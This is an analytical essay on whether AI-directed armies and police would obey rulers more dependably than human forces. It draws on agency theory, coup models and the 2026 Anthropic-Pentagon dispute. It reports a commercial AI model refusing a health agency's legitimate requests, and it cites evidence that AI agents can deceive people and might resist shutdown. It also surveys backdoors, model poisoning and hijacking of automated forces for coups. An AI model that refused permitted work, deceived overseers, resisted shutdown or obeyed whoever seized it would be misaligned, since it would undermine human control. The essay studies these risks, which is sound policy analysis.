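# Would AI-directed armies and police be more loyal than human ones?

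## What it means for an armed force to be dependable

Every government, lawful or not, depends on soldiers and police for tasks such as guarding borders and clearing streets. Soldiers and police sometimes *defect*, which means that they refuse orders, desert, or change sides. Machines that run on artificial intelligence (AI) might lack a soldier's reasons to defect, but they might also fail a ruler in ways that no soldier could.

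In this report, the *controller* is the person or body whose orders a force exists to carry out, whether or not they hold power lawfully. An *AI-directed force* consists of military or police machines that rely largely on AI to decide how they move, coordinate or choose targets.

Suppose a crowd has filled the central square of a capital, and the ruler orders 1,000 units to clear it. A unit may be a soldier, a police officer or an armed robot. Whichever they are, the ruler wants the square empty by nightfall and no trouble anywhere else. This order can go wrong in every way that a force can fail its controller.

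### How an order travels

The ruler's order to clear the square is one sentence long, and nobody could carry it out as it stands. It has to pass down a chain of command, in which each leader answers to the one above and turns the order into smaller, more definite ones for those below. Suppose every leader directs ten subordinates. The ruler gives the order to ten company commanders. Each of them takes one street or one side of the square and divides the work among ten squad leaders, who each direct ten units. By then 110 people have helped interpret the order. One of them, probably a squad leader, has to decide what to do about a man who sits down on the pavement and will not move, a case the ruler never thought about.

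Armies regard this gap as normal. In its 2019 command manual, *ADP 6-0*, the U.S. Army assumes that no plan can account for every possibility and that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat. It therefore uses an approach called mission command, in which the commander states the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist at its end (together, the "commander's intent") and leaves much of the method to subordinates. Each commander's intent must also fit within that of the commander two levels up. A squad leader in the square would therefore need to know what the ruler wants, as well as what the company commander said.

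Commanders have long set goals for their subordinates and let them decide how to reach them. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, told William Sherman to break up the opposing army and push into the enemy's interior, but expressly declined to give him a plan for doing it. Prussian reformers had been working towards the same practice since Napoleon beat them at Jena. The German version required officers to adapt to what they saw, even when this meant going against earlier directives. In such a system, commanders delegate authority but still answer for whatever their subordinates do.

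So a well-run human army lets soldiers depart from the letter of an order if doing so serves the order's purpose. With machines, somebody or something still has to make those judgements. The same manual also sets out the Army's view that war is a human endeavour which machines and calculations cannot precisely control. Seven years later, American commanders nevertheless rely heavily on software.

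### What AI does in armed forces now

Most military AI in use today either helps people to decide or steers a machine through part of its task.

The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, helps commanders decide by combining intelligence and data from separate sources, and it speeds up the work of finding and striking targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Stanley presented AI as a tool that helps military leaders decide better and faster, which leaves the decision with them, though at that pace people may have had little time to weigh each target. Maven has also replaced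 "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. This consolidation could make Maven a single point of failure, a component whose loss or capture disables or hands over everything that relies on it.

The Ukrainian attack drone Lupynis-10-TFL-1 belongs to the steering kind. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight. The pilot flies the drone with a control stick, picks a target on a video screen and waits for a red flash that signals the drone has locked on. The pilot then lets go of the stick, and a small onboard computer flies the last 500 metres using image-recognition software trained on hours of combat footage. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, partly because it is hard to jam.

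Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guide themselves, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Once those drones are in the air, AI chooses the target, but people still decide how many to launch, when, and towards which city.

*'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how Ukraine, short of infantry, increasingly holds its front line with machines. Russian sources reported an assault near the town of Lyman by 28 armed ground robots, far fewer than the thousand in the square, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (November 2026). In December, a Ukrainian brigade tested an AI navigation system for a ground robot on a combat mission, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT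 in Combat* (2026) called a world first. If it was, people had steered the earlier robots.

Governments intend to keep automating their armed forces. In September 2026, the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, on the same level as the headquarters that command U.S. forces across whole regions of the world (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The U.S. Army is also developing software agents that would break into an enemy's computers and "neutralize" targets there on their own. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes this programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, as being at an early stage.

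A wider survey also suggests a collection of separate systems rather than a unified force. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) used public information from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries. Fourteen were in deployment. They included planning software, drones, armed ground vehicles and patrol boats. Such systems range from remotely controlled to fully autonomous, and some can change their level of autonomy from one mission to the next.

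No state has an AI-directed army, in which AI would take a ruler's one-sentence order, divide it into tasks, send out the units and deal with people on the street. The systems above are also weapons of war, and training a drone to recognise tanks does not teach it to tell a protester from someone walking home. Evidence about how an AI-directed force would behave must come from these partial systems, from experiments on AI models, and from older technologies that raised similar problems. This evidence is indirect and deserves less confidence than the long record of what human armies have done.

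### Loyalty, obedience and dependability

People often use "loyal" for any force that does its job, and the word then hides three separate things.

*Loyalty* is caring about the controller's cause, and *obedience* is following orders. A force is *dependable* if it does what the controller orders, when ordered, and nothing else. Doing what the controller orders here includes achieving the outcome the controller wants from the order, not only following its wording. Otherwise, dependability would add nothing to obedience.

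An obedient force can be undependable. A battalion might be ordered to hold a bridge until relief arrives, in order to protect the city behind it. If the enemy crosses at a ford two kilometres upstream and the battalion stays at the bridge, the controller can lose the city even though nobody disobeyed. The Army's doctrine of intent exists largely to prevent this.

A disloyal force can be dependable. A company of hired guards might despise the ruler and not care about a coup, yet still clear protesters from the square whenever ordered, because the ruler pays them at the end of every shift, nobody else offers more, and they have families to feed. The arrangement may collapse when the money runs out, but until then the ruler can depend on them.

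This distinction lets us compare human and AI forces without settling the hard question of whether a machine can care about a cause. We can judge both a robot and a sergeant by their conduct, asking whether each did what its controller wanted.

### Two tests, and dependable for whom

The dependability of any armed force is most usefully split into two tests, whether it acts whenever its controller orders and whether it refrains from acting at all other times. Nuclear strategists developed this distinction. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes the always-never dilemma, in which American political leaders demanded that nuclear weapons always be ready for use, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without authority. Arceneaux, a political scientist, summarises the demand as weapons that always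 launch when ordered and never launch without proper authorisation.

A remedy for one failing often worsens the other. From the 1950s, American presidents gave some senior officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. Up to seven commanders held this authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. It helped with "always" because the weapons could still be used if Washington were destroyed. But it could work only if such an officer could issue a launch order that everyone further down would accept as genuine. As Feaver and Geers point out, the same officer could then make an unauthorised order look authorised, so "never" depended on that officer's integrity.

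The tests also differ in how much failure a controller can accept, so a force that looks excellent on the first may be intolerable on the second. Suppose that each of the 1,000 units has a 1 percent chance of not turning out when ordered. About ten stay behind, and the ruler hardly notices. Now suppose that each unit has, on any given day, one chance in 100,000 of opening fire without an order. Over a year, 1,000 units make 365,000 unit-days, so the ruler should expect three or four such shootings, and the chance of at least one is about 97 percent. A single shooting might bring a much larger crowd into the square the next morning. These figures are invented, and they assume that units fail independently, which is often untrue of people and may be even less true of machines running the same software.

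Both tests refer to the controller, but they leave open who that controller should be. Suppose the ruler gives the order at noon, and at one o'clock a general who has obtained the ruler's codes tells the same 1,000 machines to leave the square and surround the palace. Machines that check only the codes will promptly carry out both orders. They are then dependable for the general but no longer for the ruler, though the machines themselves haven't changed. Because they obey whoever holds the codes, they aren't loyal to anyone in particular. A designer could instead try to bind the machines to one named person, an arrangement known as *singular loyalty*, in which an AI openly obeys one person or small group above law and institutions. That would shut out the general, but also parliament and the courts.

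Nuclear planners faced this problem too. Alongside "always" and "never", Feaver and Geers list a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. This demand concerns whose orders count. Where the constitution puts an elected assembly in control, a force that serves a president against that assembly has failed, however smoothly it runs. A dependable force is also not necessarily a good one, since the people in the square may owe their lives to soldiers who fail the first test by refusing to fire.

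### The two opposed claims

Two views about machine forces seem to contradict each other. One is that machines would give rulers the total obedience that no human army has ever offered. The other is that machine obedience is brittle, because the machines may obey perfectly until someone breaks their obedience, and then serve that person instead.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the upheavals that very rapid AI progress might cause, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make both claims within a few paragraphs. They first argue that even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can leave or overthrow their leader. If AI aligned with the dictator's commands could do the coalition's work, the dictator would no longer need those supporters. A military and police force of drones and robots could follow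 orders with "total loyalty" and crush any revolt.

But they also argue that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because someone could take over the AI systems that control them. The methods they list are political subversion, backdoors (hidden features that change a system's behaviour on a particular signal), instructions secretly added by insiders, and cyber-attack. Those responsible might be foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the force, or officeholders who want more power than the law allows. In a footnote, they add that an enemy would find cyber-attack especially attractive because a successful hack can give the attacker a working army, whereas bombing only destroys it.

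The two claims are compatible. The first is that a dictator can do without the coalition if the machines are aligned with the dictator's commands. The second gives reasons to doubt that they would be aligned, or would stay aligned. The promise of total obedience mainly concerns the first test, since obedient machines would not stay in barracks as soldiers sometimes do. The warning about takeover mainly concerns the second test and the question of whose orders count. A ruler could have complete obedience at first and still face a takeover later.

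Brittleness also has a simpler meaning that doesn't involve a plot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the word for the rapid drop in performance when an AI system meets conditions outside its training, including differences that a person would think irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The operators may not notice such an error, and although it isn't disloyalty, it may be just as serious for a ruler who needs a square cleared by nightfall.

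The two claims are not equally well supported. MacAskill and Moorhouse can cite an established work of political science, *The Logic of Political Survival*, for the claim that human rulers depend on supporters who can abandon them. Their claim about AI-directed armies is a forecast, because no such army exists yet.

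## Why human forces obey, and why they sometimes do not

In 1989 East Germany's rulers learned how much they depended on people who could disobey them. Their secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and his minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered it to stop the spreading protests by arresting large numbers of people and holding them indefinitely. The local Stasi offices ignored the order. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) recount the episode in *Strength in Numbers* and argue that a security force's budget and headcount do not show its real strength.

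### The principal-agent problem

Economists would call Honecker's trouble a *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act for you (the principal) when their aims differ from yours and you cannot see all they do. Here, the ruler is the principal and the soldiers are the agents.

Soldiers' aims and actions are partly hidden from the ruler. Some soldiers may share the crowd's politics or have cousins in it. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) traces such conflicts to officials' ideological differences with the regime and their need to respond to the people they serve. A squad can arrive late, fire over people's heads, or report that the street was impassable. The ruler may be unable to check, because officials on the spot sometimes know better than their superiors which protests they can control by force. According to *Functionaries of Repression*, this knowledge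 gives them room to defy orders.

A controller has four main tools against disobedience. Selection means choosing people whose aims already match the controller's, for instance by recruiting guards from the ruler's home region. Pay gives soldiers a stake in the ruler's survival. Monitoring, for example through informers in the ranks, reveals what soldiers are doing, and punishment deters them from refusing orders.

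The tools work poorly on a force that operates out of sight. Dragu and Gieczewski model a ruler who gives a security chief a budget, B. The chief spends an amount S on protecting the regime and pockets the rest, and the ruler can neither see S nor punish a low one. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the force's competence, which only the chief knows. If the regime falls, the chief loses a fraction γ of the pocketed money and keeps the remainder, perhaps in a foreign bank. The chief therefore maximises

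(B − S) × (1 − γ + γαS),

which is the money pocketed multiplied by the share of it that the chief expects to keep. The best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

or zero if that comes out negative. Take a budget of 0.6 (the model measures money on a scale from 0 to 1) and a competence of 0.9. A chief who would lose everything along with the ruler spends half the budget on protection, because someone who spent it all would have nothing left to protect. A chief who could keep a fifth of the money spends about 27 percent of the budget, and one who could keep two-fifths spends nothing.

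The assumption that the ruler cannot punish is less extreme than it may seem. Events that fully test a security force, such as mass uprisings, are rare, and a ruler whose force fails one will probably lose power and with it the means to punish anybody.

### When a soldier obeys

A simple inequality describes the choice facing one soldier in the square. The soldier obeys if

w + pF ≥ c.

Here w is the value of the pay and privileges that the soldier keeps only by obeying, p is the probability that the ruler will punish a refusal, and F is how bad the punishment would be. The moral cost, c, weighs against obeying and is how much the soldier minds doing what the order requires. We can measure w, F and c in dollars, so that c is the smallest sum that would persuade the soldier to do it if nobody made any threats.

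Suppose w is $500, the punishment is as bad as losing $20,000, and the chance of punishment is 50 percent. The left side is then $10,500. A soldier who puts the moral cost of making arrests at $200 will make them for the pay alone. The same soldier might put the moral cost of firing into the crowd at $5,000, and would do it only for fear of punishment. If the chance of punishment fell to 20 percent, the left side would fall to $4,500 and the soldier would refuse out of conscience, which is called *moral defection*.

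Loyalty affects the soldier's decision through c, the moral cost of firing. A soldier who thinks the crowd deserves to be fired on has a moral cost near zero or even negative. The other terms depend on the ruler staying in power to pay and punish. If the soldiers think the ruler has only a 40 percent chance of lasting the month, the original $10,500 shrinks to $4,200, which is too little to make our soldier fire. Frugé (2019), in a formal model of leaders and the agents who repress for them, likewise finds that power, cost and uncertainty all affect the agent's decision.

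Nobody can measure these quantities in a real soldier, but the inequality shows whether each one makes obedience more or less likely, and what is missing when a machine replaces the soldier.

### The guardianship dilemma

Besides refusing orders, soldiers can overthrow a ruler, because an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this problem the *guardianship dilemma*. A ruler who weakens the army for fear of a coup may leave it too weak to stop an uprising.

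Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), in the *American Political Science Review*, models two ways an army can be disloyal. It can stage a coup, or it can decline to defend the ruler and let outsiders take over. In the always-never dilemma, a coup is a failure of "never" and standing aside is a failure of "always".

An invented example shows why it matters that the army can stand aside. Suppose the officers receive 10 if the ruler survives an uprising, 15 if they carry out a successful coup, and nothing if they fight or plot and lose. A weak army would beat the crowd 70 percent of the time and succeed in a coup 40 percent of the time. Fighting for the ruler is then worth 7 to the officers and a coup is worth 6, so they would fight if those were their only choices. But if the crowd's leaders would let them keep 8 after taking power, they do best by staying in barracks. If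 the ruler builds up the army until it would beat the crowd 90 percent of the time and succeed in a coup 70 percent of the time, fighting is worth 9, standing aside is still worth 8, and a coup is worth 10.5, so the officers now do best by overthrowing him.

On these numbers, keeping the army too weak for a coup does not make it defend the ruler. Much depends on how officers expect to fare under the next ruler, and those who expect the crowd's leaders to jail them have little reason to stand aside. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the armed forces of Syria and Bahrain killed or injured many people to defend their rulers, those of Egypt and Tunisia held back, and those of Libya and Yemen split, with some units defecting together while others stayed.

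### Why refusal spreads

A soldier who refuses an order is less likely to be punished if many comrades refuse too. Suppose the ruler has enough military police and cells to punish 100 soldiers. If more than 100 refuse, each one's chance of punishment is 100 divided by the number who refuse. The soldier who puts the moral cost of firing at $5,000 obeys as long as that chance is at least 22.5 percent, so he will refuse once 444 others have. A comrade with a moral cost of $10,000 will refuse once 210 others have, and anyone with a moral cost above $20,500 will refuse even if no one else does. Leduc (2026) describes the same "safety in numbers" among protesters, where punishment stops deterring people once the movement is large enough.

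The 444 and the 210 are what the sociologist Mark Granovetter called *thresholds*. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must do something before that person will join in. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. He then replaced the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The same person breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

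The same thing could happen among the soldiers facing the crowd. Two battalions might hold almost identical opinions, yet every soldier in one mutinies while only one soldier in the other is court-martialed. Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does, so a ruler who sees only one court martial cannot conclude that the battalion is content. The example also suggests that a ruler could make mutiny less likely by removing the first refuser before others notice, or by posting companies in separate streets so that each sees few of the others.

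*Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* applies game theory to the people who carry out repression. It finds that once dissent is strong enough, agents who expect their colleagues to disobey will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order at all. Soldiers may not need to see anyone refuse, since a rumour that the next battalion has gone home could be enough. The effect should be greatest in regimes between democracy and full autocracy.

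Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how much one person can matter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated his model but let people act slightly at random, so that someone occasionally joined before reaching their threshold or failed to join after passing it. The sensitivity to one missing person largely disappeared, because someone else eventually joined by chance and filled the gap. Chance also started cascades in groups that had too few instigators, and these effects grew with the size of the group. If soldiers behave this way, arresting a ringleader among 1,000 of them would help a ruler less than Granovetter's example of 100 people suggests. However, these are simulations, and real soldiers are also under pressure from their officers.

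### Replacing the soldier with a machine

If AI-directed robots replaced every soldier in the square, how much of agency theory would still apply? The legal scholar Noam Kolt asks this about software agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He is concerned with AI systems that shop, book travel and do office work, so applying his analysis to armed robots goes further than he did.

Much of the theory also applies to AI agents. Someone who gives an AI agent a task still knows less than they would like about what it can do, and must leave it some discretion. Kolt points to the common-law rule that agents must interpret their instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. American squad leaders work under a similar rule, and a robot facing the man who sits down on the pavement would need one too. AI agents can also create other agents to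 share a task, so in the square it would be unclear whether a machine recruited by another machine answers to that machine or to the ruler.

The tools that a controller uses on human forces work much less well on machines, starting with pay. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A designer could give a machine resources of its own to care about, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Also, human agents mostly cause trouble through their motives, whereas AI agents often cause it through incompetence, such as mistaking a folded umbrella for a rifle, which pay would not fix.

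Losing pay as a tool mostly helps the ruler. Robots won't desert over unpaid wages, and a rival can't bribe them. But corruption could continue one step higher up, because the officials who buy and maintain the machines can pocket part of the budget, as the security chief did.

With machines, training and testing replace the selection of recruits. A recruiter has to guess how a nineteen-year-old will behave in front of a crowd, but developers can simulate the scene as often as they like and then copy the version of the machine that passes. This allows testing on a scale that no army could manage with recruits. To be 95 percent confident, for example, that a unit will open fire without orders on fewer than one day in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 simulated days without such a shooting.

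But the figure is meaningful only if the simulated days resemble real ones, and Kolt notes that it is hard to know an agent's abilities before using it in a new setting. A recruiter's mistake about one soldier is limited to that soldier, whereas an error that the tests miss is present in all 1,000 copies, so they could all fail together without one failure causing the next.

Monitoring an AI-directed force means inspecting its software and the records the software keeps. This should make actions easier to see, since a robot can log its position, its camera images, every order and every shot, but someone still has to interpret the logs. Kolt expects AI agents to be hard to monitor because of their speed and scale, and if other AI systems monitor them, those systems have the same weaknesses.

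An AI model's aims are harder to inspect than its actions. Engineers can read every number inside a model without learning what it tends to do, and training can leave it with aims that nobody intended. According to Kolt, scientists do not yet know how to uncover what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. He also cites evidence that such agents can already deceive people. A ruler with an excellent record of the robots' past actions may therefore have only a rough idea of what they would do if ordered to fire.

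### Loyalty without punishment

Punishment is the remaining tool. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that it will not work on an autonomous AI. No regime can threaten, try or jail one, so a state that rules by fear has no leverage over it. Veitch argues that such an AI also lacks the attitudes that bind people to a nation or party, such as honour and a readiness to sacrifice. It can only simulate them, so he does not consider "machine loyalty" to be loyalty in human terms. He concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

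One can reply that a machine without interests needs no punishment. Fear matters in the inequality because it outweighs the soldier's moral cost, c. If a robot has no conscience and no relatives in the crowd, c is zero, and it carries out the order without pay or punishment. This reply also answers much of Veitch's point about attitudes, at least for a ruler who only wants a dependable force, since hired guards can be dependable without honour or a spirit of sacrifice.

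The reply holds for machines that have no aims of their own. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest. But even an unselfish machine can have an aim that conflicts with an order. For example, training might have given the robots an aversion to harming people, which would act like a moral cost above zero that the ruler could not offset. A ruler who misjudges a soldier's conscience can still use fear to get obedience, but fear would not work on a machine whose training he had misjudged.

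The ruler can instead have engineers retrain a faulty machine or switch it off, and retraining can change its behaviour more directly than prison changes a sergeant's. But the engineers have to notice the fault first, and they may not have time to fix it during an uprising. Kolt adds that shutting agents down can be disruptive where much depends on them, and that some may be able to resist. If robots were built to fear being switched off, so that threats would work on them, they would also have a reason to resist.

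Veitch is therefore right that the ruler loses a safeguard, but the machines would not necessarily be less dependable than soldiers. That depends on whether the machines' training goes wrong more often than fear fails to keep people obedient, as it failed in the Stasi's local offices. Nobody can yet make this comparison for an AI-directed army.

Fear would still work on the people around the machines. Somebody has to write the software, pass on the orders and charge the batteries, and these people earn wages, have consciences and fear prison. Suppose 30 technicians replace the 1,000 soldiers. The ruler has far fewer people to vet, pay and watch, but each of them matters more. If 30 soldiers refuse, 970 are still in the square, whereas 30 technicians who walk out together might stop the whole operation. A technician able to redirect the robots could attempt a coup without persuading a single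 soldier. The guardianship dilemma would remain, but the danger would come from the few people who can give the machines orders.

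## Whether machines would refuse an order

A ruler with 30 trustworthy technicians still needs robots that will obey his orders. The argument that they would obey assumes that rulers need the cooperation of many people, that machines can replace those people, and that engineers can build the machines to obey one person. If all three assumptions are true, the ruler no longer has to fear that the force itself will defect.

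### The argument for machine obedience

The record of human armies is good evidence for the premise about cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the premise to the whole state. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence even where they cannot vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this influence, along with soldiers' ability to refuse orders, even if nobody plots to. Governments might automate one task after another for ordinary reasons such as cost.

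No state can yet replace all its soldiers, but a ruler could gain a lot from replacing some. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) points to the West Bank, where Israeli cameras, microphones, drones and spy software allow surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million Palestinians. People still make the arrests there. In October 2017 Israeli forces detained a labourer because Facebook's software had mistranslated his "Good morning" as "Hurt them", and they released him once they found the mistake.

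A ruler or a rebel general may not need to automate much of an army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

The remaining premise, that engineers can build machines to obey one person, is the most doubtful. Harari wrote that we should fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He argued that AI need not become conscious as it becomes more intelligent, so we should not expect the murderous robots of science fiction. But a machine can refuse an order without being conscious. Chatbots now routinely refuse some requests, such as explaining how to make nerve gas, because their developers trained them to. Harari's prediction is therefore wrong if "masters" means whoever is giving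 the orders, though it is closer to right if the word means the developers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that military machines are unlikely to be loyal to a single leader by default, because armed forces would be under pressure to buy machines that follow the law and outsiders would scrutinise what they bought. But it warns that leaders could get this singular loyalty anyway. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for machines that obey the head of state would sound proper.

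In one of its scenarios, which requires no conspiracy, officials rush to buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

To prevent this, Forethought wants fully autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. Today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Commanders may not want to let a machine judge what is legal, particularly in a constitutional crisis when courts and ministers disagree about the law. A leader could also use AI to write legal justifications good enough to persuade the machines.

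The argument for obedience is therefore strongest as a claim that someone could build obedient machines and that rulers would want them. It doesn't follow that any particular machine would obey.

### Where a refusal comes from

Soldiers decide for themselves whether to refuse an order. But an AI system usually refuses because somebody at the company that made it decided it should, and the company can usually reverse that decision.

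The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the U.S. government, describes three layers of protection in the public version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers sign a usage policy that rules out certain applications.

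Claude Gov, the version for national security work, is more permissive. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, which is only a contract. If an officer used Claude Gov for something the contract ruled out, the only obstacle would be the model's training.

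In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the commercial version's protections led it to refuse some of the agency's requests. Nobody had intended this, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix it. The episode is small, but it shows an AI system refusing legitimate work for a government. A ruler who wants a square cleared by nightfall may not be able to wait for a fix, as a health agency usually can.

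Developers can also build models that refuse few requests. According to Forethought, employees of AI companies already have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. A ruler who wanted an obedient model would therefore be asking for something that already exists.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the U.S. government and Anthropic fought in public over who should decide what a military AI may be used for.

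American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms had always ruled out two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two.

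Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to the department. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The dispute became more urgent after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, which supplies software to the military, whether the operation had used Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this a routine question, while Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access to Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the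 next fight like this one" and left Americans at risk. Until shortly before, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified use, so the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used its tools.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

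Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here". The military kept using Claude in its war with Iran.

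### What each side feared

Michael's main objection was that Anthropic's preferences are "baked into the model". The department cannot read a preference acquired in training and plan around it, as it can with a restriction in a contract. Such a preference might also affect lawful work that the contract allows. For example, a model with a trained preference against autonomous weapons might give slightly worse help to the engineers who design them, and people might not notice.

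He also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model", training it to be useless to the military, to make things up on purpose or to ignore instructions. In a four-page memorandum, he warned that Anthropic itself might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines. If that is right, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission.

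Anthropic replied that it could not do what the memorandum described, because once a model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot see the department's requests, change the model or switch it off. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. Amodei also accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

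This answers the fear of mid-battle interference well, and the government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It answers the complaint about built-in preferences less well, because a model that nobody can alter still has the preferences it acquired in training. Testing can find some of them. The court remarked that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases, but testers find only the biases they think to look for.

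The fear of poisoning applies to every supplier, because a rogue developer could just as easily work for a company that accepts all the department's terms. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael's own remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms, which addresses this risk better than banning one.

The department and the company also feared different failures. Michael feared that a machine would not act when ordered, which is a failure of "always" in the always-never dilemma. Amodei, at least on autonomous weapons, feared a failure of "never", in which a machine would kill people whom nobody had meant it to kill.

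### The position in the courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases. By late 2026, it had won one and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She concluded that the government had mainly wanted to punish the company for criticising it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But she accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

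On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in this case is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges were willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

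The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it cannot alter a model already in use. It said the department will need new models, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Katsas had raised this at the hearing in May, when he said AI in three months would be "totally different" from today's, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is probably the department's best argument, because an army that thoroughly tests one version and then replaces it has to establish again what the new version will refuse.

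Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Her distinction also matters for dependability, because a commander has time to replace a supplier that announces its limits in advance, but gets no warning from a saboteur.

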